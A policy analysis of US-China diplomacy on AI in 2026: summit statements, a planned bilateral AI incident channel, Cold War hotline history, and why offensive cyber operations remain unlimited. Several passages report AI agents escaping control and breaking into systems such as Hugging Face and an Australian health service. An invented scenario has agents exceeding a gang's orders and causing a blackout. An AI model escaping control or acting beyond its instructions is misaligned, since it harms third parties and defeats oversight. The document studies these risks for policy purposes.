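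Bessent's plan differed from the proposal Reuters reported, in which laboratories would have shared information to stop attacks before they spread. Under his plan, governments would tell each other about incidents that had already happened. It also extended beyond hacking, since an AI system that crashed a stock market could be a national security event. But each government would presumably decide for itself which incidents were serious enough to report. The Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified, because the intruder shut nothing down.

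Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc describes those controls as the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. So China entered the summit without the concession it had reportedly hoped for, and it had not yet accepted a proposal from the United States.

The Chinese account didn't mention the American proposal. Xinhua, the state news agency, described the exchanges as candid and constructive and listed AI-related issues alongside trade and investment. Li told reporters that the talks had been "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. China Daily, the state newspaper, ran Xinhua's report under the headline *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), so Chinese officials were not trying to hide that subject. They may have wanted to leave the announcement to Xi and Trump.

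On 24 September He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, described the New York session as the "first dialogue on AI" under the two countries' trade consultations, then in their eighth round (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The AI talks that Reuters' sources had expected therefore took place, a little later than forecast, as part of a trade negotiation. This is consistent with the White House official's statement that nobody had planned a separate meeting.

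The arrangement added AI to a channel that was already working, but it put trade officials in charge. One of Reuters' sources had said in July that China wanted technical discussions. These four officials were unlikely to hold them, though working-level teams stayed on for a second day. Bessent said the two sides had agreed to meet again and gave no further details (The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026)).

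None of the four has said on the record that AI-directed cyberattacks came up in New York. Bessent may well have used them as an example of a national security event, since his government had reportedly put them at the top of its list.

### Trump and Xi in the Oval Office

Hours before he received Xi on 24 September, Trump wrote on Truth Social that super intelligence would be "a big topic of discussion" but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He claimed that China took the same position and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Two days earlier, he had told the United Nations that his government would encourage the technology and reject any global mechanism to control it (Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026)). Reuters reported that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews'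 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

The Department of Justice can prosecute an American company or a criminal whom the police can arrest, but it can do much less against another government's hackers, as the 2014 charges showed.

The presidents talked for about 90 minutes. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, which Stan quotes, Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". He also said AI must stay under human control and the two countries should not "guard against each other". The last remark may have been a complaint about export controls.

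At the 2024 Geneva talks, the United States had complained about China's "misuse" of AI. Xi was now offering to work with the United States to prevent misuse, which was easier to say because it accused nobody. He could have meant hacking, but the word was as vague as it had been in Geneva.

In the same readout, Trump says that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. The White House had not published its own readout by the next morning, so China is the only source for these remarks. They sound quite unlike his post from that day, though a president can support talks on AI and still oppose new rules. Neither president appears to have proposed a rule, so Trump was right in that limited sense that China agreed with him.

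### The same three sentences in two texts

The White House published its fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. The Chinese government's list of eight outcomes followed on the 26th (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)). Each document has three sentences on the AI dialogue and the incident channel. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduces the American sentences in full.

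| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "Exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
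| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cyberattacks | Not in these sentences | Not mentioned |

The word "cyber" does not appear in the Chinese list or in the White House's three sentences. The Korea Times' long summary of the rest of the fact sheet, which covers Iran, coal, rare earths and farm trade, doesn't mention hacking either.

The sentences match so closely that negotiators almost certainly wrote them, so officials on both sides had a chance to include cyberattacks and didn't. The published record doesn't show whether American negotiators asked to include cyberattacks and were refused, settled on "incidents" as a word that China could accept, or never pressed the point. As with the nuclear sentence in Lima, the wording accuses neither government of anything.

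The AI passage has less detail than the trade results. The White House reported that the two sides had agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and that China planned to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. On AI, it gave only a topic, a month and a channel that did not yet exist. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would tell the other.

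The differences in wording are small, but one caused some confusion later. The American text allowed the next round to take place in October, while the Chinese text put it in November. Both call it the "next" exchange, which makes sense only if the New York talks were the first.

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list does not include this agreement and uses "AI" throughout, so the agreement is at level three on the scale of evidence, one level below the dialogue.

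American officials wanted to show how little they had conceded. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He was objecting to worldwide rules, which doesn't exclude a narrow promise between two governments. Taken with Trump's post, though, his remark suggests that the White House wanted to exchange information about AI but not to accept limits on it.

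The Chinese list ends with a promise by the armed forces to conclude a memorandum on "crisis communication and prevention" as soon as possible. This could matter for hacking, because some hackers belong to the same institutions as the soldiers who would use a crisis line, while the trade negotiators do not. But the promise doesn't mention computers. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

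### What Bessent promised in November

On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American group that promotes ties between the two countries. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, which he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also expected them to set up a direct channel so that either could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)).

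Neither Newsroom America's summary nor Reuters' report of the speech mentions cyberattacks. Bessent also described the channel more narrowly than he had in New York in September, when he proposed notice of any AI incident that amounted to a national security event. He now described it as covering incidents involving a country's own models, which sounds like an arrangement for accidents and loss of control. OpenAI could report through Washington that its agents had escaped and broken into a laboratory in Shanghai, but a government that had ordered the same break-in would have no reason to report it.

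Testing is the part of the plan most closely connected to hacking. The cyber ranges that AISI uses are one way to evaluate a model before release. Officials from both countries could compare how they build such tests and what results should worry them, without revealing how well any particular model performs.

An exchange of actual results would be lopsided. American officials can download and test China's leading models, as CAISI did with Kimi K3 in July, but Chinese officials can't do that with Mythos, the model that topped their reported list of concerns. They might therefore learn more from the talks than the Americans would, which gives them a reason to attend and Washington a reason to be careful.

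Bessent sounded more willing to go further than Trump had in September. He said that as the technology advances, "so will the need to engage in new areas of risk management". He immediately added that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, and that their interests and approaches would not always coincide.

### The hour in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, compared with 90 minutes in the Oval Office. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump talked about Iran, the Strait of Hormuz, the new trade board and American farmers in his opening remarks. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or export controls. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced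 chips.

*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xinhua's account of the meeting, reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the "security risks" of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Xinhua evidently accepted Trump's own term for the technology, while Xi still says "AI".

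Xi also said that cooperation against telecommunications and online fraud had produced results and could go deeper. This is the closest the Chinese account comes to mentioning hacking. Such fraud is committed by criminals, so neither government has to discuss its own agencies when addressing it.

Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). He had also talked of guardrails after the Beijing summit, then opposed new ones in September. He didn't explain what a guardrail would be on any of these occasions, so it would be unwise to read much into the change.

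Bessent made the most specific statement. On 20 November, back from Shenzhen, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

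Xinhua's account doesn't mention military decisions, and Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. The agreement therefore stays at level two, supported only by one participant's word. Bessent may have been giving his own, more concrete version of Xi's line about human control, which Xi had also used in September without mentioning the armed forces. Or the presidents may have reached a real understanding that neither bureaucracy has written down yet. Biden and Xi produced a matching written sentence on nuclear weapons in 2024, so it is reasonable to ask why a broader principle didn't get one.

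In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. He was arguing for competition and did not claim that Trump had raised those attacks with Xi.

### Would the military principle cover a cyber operation?

Bessent gave at least two versions of the principle in one interview. The broader version is that people take part in any military decision that AI makes. The narrower one, which he repeated, is that no "major military operation" starts without a human being involved. Both would presumably apply to missiles and drones, but whether they apply to hacking depends on what counts as military, what counts as major, and how much a person has to do to be involved.

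A principle for armed forces would exclude much of the hacking that states do, including that of China's Ministry of State Security, which is a civilian service. It would also exclude criminals and companies, so it wouldn't cover the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, even though that was the clearest case of AI acting without human direction.

The word "major" excludes more. An attack that blacked out a city would surely qualify. Pre-positioning, or gaining access to the city's power grid for later use, probably wouldn't, because it disrupts nothing at first. The important decision, whether to use that access, might come years later. By then an AI agent could have selected the grid, found the way in and prepared the attack, leaving a person only the last step to approve.

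Involvement is the easiest condition to meet. Even the operators of the 2025 Claude campaign, who left most of the work to the model, chose the targets and approved the main steps. A military unit that ran an operation the same way could truthfully say that people had been involved. So could an officer who told an agent to disable the cranes at a foreign port and then left it unsupervised.

The principle would therefore only prohibit armed forces from letting AI start a destructive cyberattack without a human decision. They might be tempted to use such a system for defence, for example to strike back automatically at the source of an intrusion. The Hugging Face attack came through an uninvolved party's computer, so an automatic counterattack could easily have hit the wrong target. A ban would be worth having, but it would do little about the AI-directed attacks on Washington's September list,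 because people start most of them.

Compliance would also be hard to check. A victim can sometimes tell from an intrusion's speed that an AI agent was involved, but not whether a person in another country approved it first.

### Did the November round take place?

Both governments had promised another exchange on AI by the end of November. By early December, neither appears to have announced that a separate round had taken place, named attendees or published any result. Officials may still have met, but both governments had issued statements within days of the New York session.

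Bessent said in his speech only that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarises the speech as announcing a "new Shenzhen dialogue", which suggests, without support from the speech, that the round would take place there. Bessent also described the exchange on testing as something he expected, so at least that part had not happened by 10 November, even though he, Greer and He Lifeng had held a video call four days earlier. Officials from the two governments met on 13 November, but for the first session of the trade board.

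The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen may have been the promised exchange. When the fact sheet came out in September, The Korea Times wrote that its reference to the next exchange appeared to point to the Trump-Xi meeting in November. The word "exchange" is broad enough to cover that meeting, and both men mentioned AI there. If the governments count this as the exchange, they kept to the timetable, but with only a few remarks. The meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and drugs, so the presidents are unlikely to have had time for Bessent's list of testing practices.

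Officials may also have talked about AI in Shenzhen without publicity, since Bessent travelled with Trump. Or the round may have been delayed, as the first one was in the summer. On the available evidence, the dialogue has met once, in New York, as part of a trade negotiation.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. That meeting already has a full trade agenda. AsiaOne reports that the tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, would probably be dealt with there. Neither government seems to have announced anything on AI for Miami. The United States, which is hosting, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI would probably come from the two presidents alone. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which might give the AI dialogue a firmer schedule.

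### How AI-directed cyberattacks rank

AI itself reached level four in September, when both governments recorded the same dialogue and channel. AI-directed cyberattacks never got past level one.

| Summit | AI in general | AI-directed cyberattacks | Closest evidence on the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | 3 | 1 | Advance reports that talks might cover attacks by criminals and terrorists |
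| Washington, September | 4 | 1 | Reports from unnamed sources that the United States would raise them |
| Shenzhen, November | 3 | Below 1 | Bessent's remark afterwards about Chinese models, which he did not say Trump had raised |

Shenzhen ranks lowest because no official seems to have said beforehand that Trump would bring up the attacks there. It could score a one if the American intention from September is carried over. Either way, the subject became less visible in the diplomacy that autumn, while Britain's NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks rise.

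These rankings would be too low if both governments were using "incidents" to mean AI-directed attacks. Some evidence supports this reading. Stan attributed AI's place on the September agenda to the summer's stories about rogue agents, and Bessent proposed alerts two weeks after reports that AI-directed attacks topped the American list. But China has not said it understands the word this way, and Bessent's November description would exclude attacks ordered by a government. The two governments could settle the question by publishing a definition of "incident."

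## How would a US-China channel for AI incidents work?

The two governments have published one sentence about the incident channel, in which they say they will set it up. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reported that a week after that sentence appeared, Bessent still planned to propose a process for telling each other when something goes wrong with AI, and thought Beijing would agree. So they probably agreed in September that a channel should exist and left the design for later. Neither government seems to have published a design by early December.

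A working channel needs rules for six things.

| Step | What officials have made public | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "AI incidents"; Bessent says serious ones involving a country's own models | What is serious, and who decides |
| Sender and receiver | The Treasury leads for the United States; China places the AI talks under its trade consultations | Which office answers, and whether it works at night |
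| Contents | Nothing | What the first message must include |
| Deadline | Bessent expects prompt alerts | How soon the other side must reply |
| Authentication | Nothing | How the receiver knows an alert is genuine |
| Use of the information | Nothing | Who may see it, and for what purpose |

### What would count as an incident

Bessent, one of the negotiators, told Axios that the New York talks had covered AI agents that escape control and private groups that use AI for cyber or biological attacks. He presumably wants the channel for these two dangers. By his account, the ministers discussed AI-enabled hacking, but not hacking by either government.

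The threshold for an alert has to be fairly high, because minor incidents are common. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, cites CLTR, a British organisation that had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems escaping control by August, 306 of them in July alone. At July's rate, reporting every case would mean about ten alerts a day, and the staff receiving them would soon stop reading them.

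A US-China channel could require a notice whenever a model enters the other government's systems or its critical infrastructure, whether or not it causes damage. This would make more sense than reporting only damaging incidents, which would exclude cases like one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the service had been Chinese, its administrators might have taken the model for an American spy.

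The governments also have to decide who applies the threshold. Huxiu reports that they have not settled whether one side alone can judge a threat to be serious, and that China insists on reciprocity. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recommended before the September talks that the two sides establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. The governments could avoid part of the problem by letting either one ask about an incident and requiring the other to answer, since the victim of an intrusion often notices it before the country it came from does.

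Bessent's phrase about a country's own models is hard to apply when an incident involves several countries. Suppose a gang in a third country downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on rented computers in Virginia. A Chinese company made the model, an American company hosts it and the gang controls it, so both governments could deny that the incident was theirs. The channel would work better if it didn't depend on ownership, because both governments could then help without accepting blame. The government that can reach the computers could have them disconnected, and the one that can reach the developer could ask how the model is likely to behave.

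### Who would send an alert, and what it would contain

China's commerce ministry said in September that it would stay in close contact with Washington on follow-up work under the trade consultations, Global Times reported. But Huxiu noted that no Chinese office had publicly taken charge of the channel, and EconoTimes found two months later that public statements still did not say who would staff it. Trade and finance officials can negotiate a channel, but they would need technical staff on call at all hours to assess messages about a runaway AI agent.

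Godek and Elmgren offer the fullest design in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They propose a coordinating group with specialist subgroups that include technical officials, companies and both military and civilian cybersecurity staff. The group would send alerts, agree on definitions, share information routinely and review incidents. Existing military channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones. Including both kinds of cybersecurity staff matters because a victim rarely knows at first whether an intruder is a soldier, a spy or a criminal, and so wouldn't know which of two separate channels to use.

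A government can't report an incident that its companies haven't told it about. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion five days before OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. A company in the other country may sometimes be the first to know. Bessent cited a case in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. If he described it correctly, an American company could have found out before Beijing did.

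The first message could be short. It would need to give the time, the affected systems, the internet addresses involved and whatever the sender knows about the model. It should also say whether anyone still controls the agents and what the sender wants the other government to do. It wouldn't have to explain the cause or name a culprit, which can take weeks. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation could begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he expects distrust to hinder it.

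Separate deadlines for acknowledging a message and answering it would help. A duty officer can confirm receipt within an hour, before knowing anything about the incident, while a useful answer may require police to find a hosting company and wake its staff. The Hugging Face break-in was over within days, so in a similar case an answer that took a week of consultations would help little.

Authentication matters more for this channel than it did for older hotlines, because AI can imitate an official's voice and a criminal might forge an alert to start a panic. Officials could exchange digital keys in person, sign each written message with them and confirm urgent messages through a second route. A valid signature would confirm who sent a message, but the message could still be false.

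The rules on using the information would be the hardest to enforce. The two governments could promise to use an alert only to stop the incident, and not to publish the alert or pass it to their hackers, but neither could check that the other kept this promise. A careful sender would assume that the other country's intelligence service reads everything, and would leave out anything that could help that service.

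### An invented case: the first 24 hours

In a hypothetical case, a power company in Ohio loses control of its switching equipment at two o'clock on a winter morning, and 300,000 homes lose power. A criminal gang in a third country has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and told a group of agents built on it to extort money from the company. The agents run on computers the gang rented in Guangzhou under a false name. The gang only wanted to lock the company's billing files, but the agents went further. Neither the US nor the Chinese government knows who or what caused the blackout.

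Without the channel, the company's security staff trace the traffic to Guangzhou by 4 a.m. and call the federal government. American analysts know that Chinese groups have hidden in power networks before, so they reasonably suspect the Chinese state. The US embassy reaches an official at the Chinese foreign ministry, who has no authority over the hosting company and takes the call as an accusation. By noon, a senator has blamed China on television. That evening, American military hackers disable the Guangzhou computers, which also run the appointment system for several Chinese clinics. Twenty-four hours after the blackout began, officials in Beijing see what appears to be an American attack on Chinese health care.

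With the channel, an American duty officer sends China the machines' addresses at 5 a.m., says that the United States is not blaming anyone yet, and asks China to disconnect the machines and preserve their contents. The Chinese desk acknowledges the message in twenty minutes. By 11 a.m. police have found the hosting company and the machines are offline. That evening China replies that the customer logged in from a third country, and offers a copy of the records. After 24 hours the Americans still don't know whether the records are genuine, but they have seen the traffic stop and have not attacked anyone.

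China might send the same reply if its own intelligence service had ordered the blackout. A denial and some forged records could persuade the Americans to relax while the intruders stayed in other power companies' networks. This danger comes from treating the reply as proof, so the Americans should keep searching their networks and warning other companies whatever Beijing tells them. They can rely on the disconnection, because they can observe it, and treat the rest as a lead to check.

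Both governments would also have reasons to hold back information that might calm the other. Suppose the agents got in through a flaw in remote-access software that forty other American power companies use. Describing the flaw would help Chinese investigators recognise the gang's tools, but it would also tell China's hackers how to break into those companies. The American officer could describe the traffic but withhold details of the flaw until the companies have fixed it.

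Protecting intelligence access is a harder problem. The National Security Agency might already have a hidden way into the Guangzhou hosting company and might have seen the gang log in from abroad. That evidence would clear the Chinese government, but the Americans would lose their access if they explained how they got it. They could send the conclusion without the evidence: "We do not believe that you ordered this." On the Chinese side, the Ministry of State Security might rent computers from the same company for its own operations. Its officers would then want to remove their traces before anyone copied the records, and the delay would look like a cover-up to American officials.

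### Accidents and state operations

A government can alert the other to an accident by explaining which system has misbehaved and how to stop it, without admitting that the state ordered anything. If a company's model escapes from a test, its government can report the escape much as it might report a chemical spill into a shared river. To encourage such reports, the two governments could agree in writing that sending an alert does not mean accepting legal responsibility. But hardly any government would use this channel to admit that its own hackers were behind an attack.

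The distinction is less clear when a government's own AI makes a mistake during a secret operation. Huxiu retells a CNN report of 18 September that an American intelligence analyst had used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East that spring. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. American aircraft had taken off and troops were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and rejected it. CNN relied on four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he knew nothing about it.

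If the troops had boarded, the United States would have had good reason to tell China quickly that it had acted on an AI error. But doing so would also have revealed an operation against a Chinese ship and something about how American intelligence works. Since the troops never boarded, the United States had no obvious incentive to tell China anything. Huxiu sees the episode as the reason for the channel, because the New York talks began two days after CNN's report. The episode seems unlikely to be the main reason, since White House officials were already talking about the need for such a channel in May.

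A government could also falsely report a deliberate operation as an accident. The receiver's best protection is to ask for details that only an accident would produce, such as records of the test from which the model escaped. A government caught lying would find it very hard to get its next alert believed, even if that alert were true.

### The record of earlier hotlines

Berkowitz noted that some people have compared the planned channel to a Cold War "red telephone". The original was a teleprinter link, not a telephone. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to set it up between their capitals, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) recounts that the Soviet embassy in Washington had to hand its telegrams to a Western Union messenger and hope he didn't stop on the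 way.

The two leaders first used the line in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. On radar, they could have looked like the start of an American intervention. Operators could send the message quickly because they were always on duty and tested the line every hour. An AI channel would mostly carry messages like this one, explaining events that look hostile but aren't.

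The nuclear risk reduction centres, which the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1988, were set up to exchange routine notices of missile launches and other events that arms agreements require each side to report. Their staff therefore handle the other side's messages constantly, not only when something has gone wrong. These exchanges have continued even when relations were very bad. In November 2024, Russia used the link between the centres to warn the United States shortly before it fired a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

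In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the system to hacking. They connected their governments' computer emergency teams, let the nuclear centres carry cyber notices, and set up a secure telephone line between a White House cybersecurity official and a senior Russian security official. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States suspended the working group meant to support these links, but the nuclear centres stayed open. On 31 October 2016 Obama's officials used them to warn Moscow against interfering in the coming presidential election. The message got through, but Russia was interfering deliberately, and Russian hackers had already stolen Democratic Party emails, which others were publishing.

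The record with China is worse, mostly because Beijing has treated answering a call as a political decision. When a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority, although the presidents already had a hotline. The two defence ministries agreed to set up their own telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that when the Americans used the hotline, it rang for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China refused the US defence secretary's request to speak to his counterpart. Its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

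Chinese officers have long argued that such lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China, and they don't want to make that safer. They also treat contact as a reward and withdraw it when they are angry, which is when the other side most needs it. Godek and Elmgren use the two militaries' regular talks on safety at sea as their model, and think these have lasted because the scope is narrow and both sides gain something. But China cancelled those talks too, in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024.

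An AI channel could fail in the same way. The best remedy is probably to let a fairly junior duty officer acknowledge messages and pass them to technical staff without asking permission. A request to disconnect four computers need not be a political event in the way that a call from a defence secretary is. China did agree to a cybercrime hotline in 2015, though there is no public record of its use.

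### The case for talking before a crisis

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues for regular contact long before anyone needs the line. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking". In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe visits to Shanghai and Beijing, where they tested ideas, got to know people and looked for common ground on the danger that AI escapes human control. They think serious official talks depend on quiet work of this kind. Steven Kelly is a retired FBI agent who twice worked on the National Security Council staff, and Mark Beall was the first head of AI strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre. Both have a stake in unofficial meetings being seen as valuable, but the record of the hotlines supports the case for regular contact. The nuclear centres, which carry daily traffic, have kept working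 through serious crises, while the US-China defence line, which officials use only occasionally, has not.

Regular contact also teaches staff what a normal message looks like, so they notice a strange one. In drills, they can discover that the two sides translate "incident" differently, or that nobody on the night shift has the key to verify a signature. Experts who spoke to Lim and Kok (2026) for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* thought the two countries could cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management through agreed protocols, despite their rivalry.

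But meetings don't always produce good habits. A former American diplomat warned in ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* that earlier talks had turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or broken down over unrelated issues. Drills with invented incidents, like the one the cybercrime ministers planned in 2015, would leave less room for such disputes than another general discussion.

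The channel would address the danger that one government retaliates for something the other didn't do. Such mistakes become more likely as more private groups get capable AI agents, even if neither government changes its behaviour. But the channel would not restrain either government, since each could use it every week and still order AI agents to search the other's power grid. That is a good reason not to count it as arms control, and officials would be misleading people if they presented it as a substitute for limits on hacking.

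The channel would also cost less than most arms agreements, since it needs some staff, secure equipment and a short list of rules. George Chen of The Asia Group told Sedensky (*Bessent*, 2026) that a notification mechanism could set a precedent for other countries. Australia might well want a similar mechanism, because an American model entered its health statistics service by mistake.

The channel is vulnerable because it is part of the trade talks. Beijing suspended military contacts over a visit to Taiwan, and it could also stop answering AI alerts if the tariff truce collapses. A permanent desk outside the trade ministries would have a better chance of surviving a tariff dispute. The channel might instead be placed under the armed forces' planned memorandum on crisis communication, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found that the Chinese statement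 announcing the memorandum gave few details, and Beijing has cut military lines first.

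## Why have the two governments not agreed to limit offensive cyber operations?

Limiting offensive cyber operations would require each government to give up secret work that it values and trust the other to do the same. The United States and China promised in 2015 not to steal business secrets through hacking, but they have not agreed to any further limits. Scholars usually point to technical obstacles, such as the difficulty of counting code or proving who was behind an intrusion. Negotiators could avoid some of these by limiting targets instead of weapons. Two political obstacles are probably harder to overcome. Both armed forces expect to need cyber operations in a war over Taiwan, and Washington has been reluctant to punish Chinese hacking when trade is at stake.

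### What each government accuses the other of

American complaints centre on two campaigns, which security researchers call Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners warned about Volt Typhoon in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. They said Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the US mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. In some networks the hackers had kept their access for at least five years. They did little there except explore and collect passwords, and they came back for up-to-date ones. In one confirmed case they had reached a control system and could have moved on to a second. The agencies had high confidence that the hackers were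 pre-positioning themselves to disrupt services in a crisis or war.

Salt Typhoon collects information. It broke into telephone companies and reportedly got into the phones of Trump and Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025). In August 2025, CISA announced a joint warning about activity overlapping with Salt Typhoon's in telecommunications, transport, hotel and military networks around the world.

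China denies such accusations, and its officials had earlier blamed Volt Typhoon on a criminal group, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. But at a half-day meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the Chinese foreign ministry, reportedly told the outgoing Biden administration that the infrastructure hacks resulted from American military support for Taiwan. The Wall Street Journal learned this from current and former US officials, who are quoted in Security Affairs' *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*. Wang did not say that China was responsible, and Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes the newspaper's description of his remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the American delegation still took them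 as a tacit admission. The two sides also discussed Salt Typhoon, according to SC Media's *US critical infrastructure attacks reportedly acknowledged by China*.

All of this comes from one side's account of one conversation. Still, officials don't usually explain the motive for something their government had no part in, so the American interpretation is probably right.

China makes similar accusations against the NSA. In April 2025, police in the city of Harbin put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list. They accused the agency of attacking the Asian Winter Games, along with energy, transport, water and telecommunications systems in the surrounding province. Zhou Hongyi, whose company 360 Security Technology helped to investigate, said the attackers had used AI to look for weaknesses and write some of the code (Cui, 2025, *Police hunt three NSA agents over cyberattacks*). He made this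 accusation seven months before Anthropic accused a Chinese group of AI-enabled hacking.

Newsday reported that the police did not say how they obtained the three names. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on China Issuing Warrants for U.S. Agents* (2025), China's foreign ministry condemned the attacks and told Washington to stop its own "groundless vilification" of China.

In a post that October, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of stealing data from the phones of staff at the National Time Service Center, which sets China's standard time, and of later trying to break into a timing system there. The ministry said it had evidence but did not include it, according to the Associated Press' *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using 'special cyberattack weapons'* (2025). The US embassy did not immediately comment.

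The American case on Volt Typhoon is better documented because the agencies published technical traces that network owners could look for, but they did not publish the intelligence that ties the group to Beijing. The Chinese accusations are plausible in general, since breaking into foreign networks is part of the NSA's job, but outsiders can't confirm these specific claims.

### Spying and preparing to attack look alike

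An agreement would have to define what it forbids. The European Leadership Network's *Cyber arms control* (2020) argues that the prospects depend on what governments want to control and what they mean by "cyber", a word that often obscures the problem. The time centre case shows why it is hard to define what to forbid. If the Chinese account is true, the NSA may only have wanted to read the staff's messages. But China's phone networks, banks and power companies rely on the centre's clocks, and the ministry warned that damage to the clocks could have disrupted all three. Chinese investigators would have found it hard to tell whether the intrusion was meant for spying or sabotage.

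The American agencies inferred Volt Typhoon's purpose from its choice of targets and its behaviour. A small water utility has few secrets that a foreign government would want, and the intruders mostly left its files alone. The inference is reasonable for a water utility but much weaker for a telephone company, where an intruder could use the same access to copy calls or cut them off.

Negotiators could avoid the question of an intruder's purpose by banning all intrusions into certain targets. If each government promised to stay out of the other's water utilities, for instance, any intrusion there would be a violation, and neither government would lose much intelligence. Telephone companies would be harder to include because both governments want to eavesdrop on their networks.

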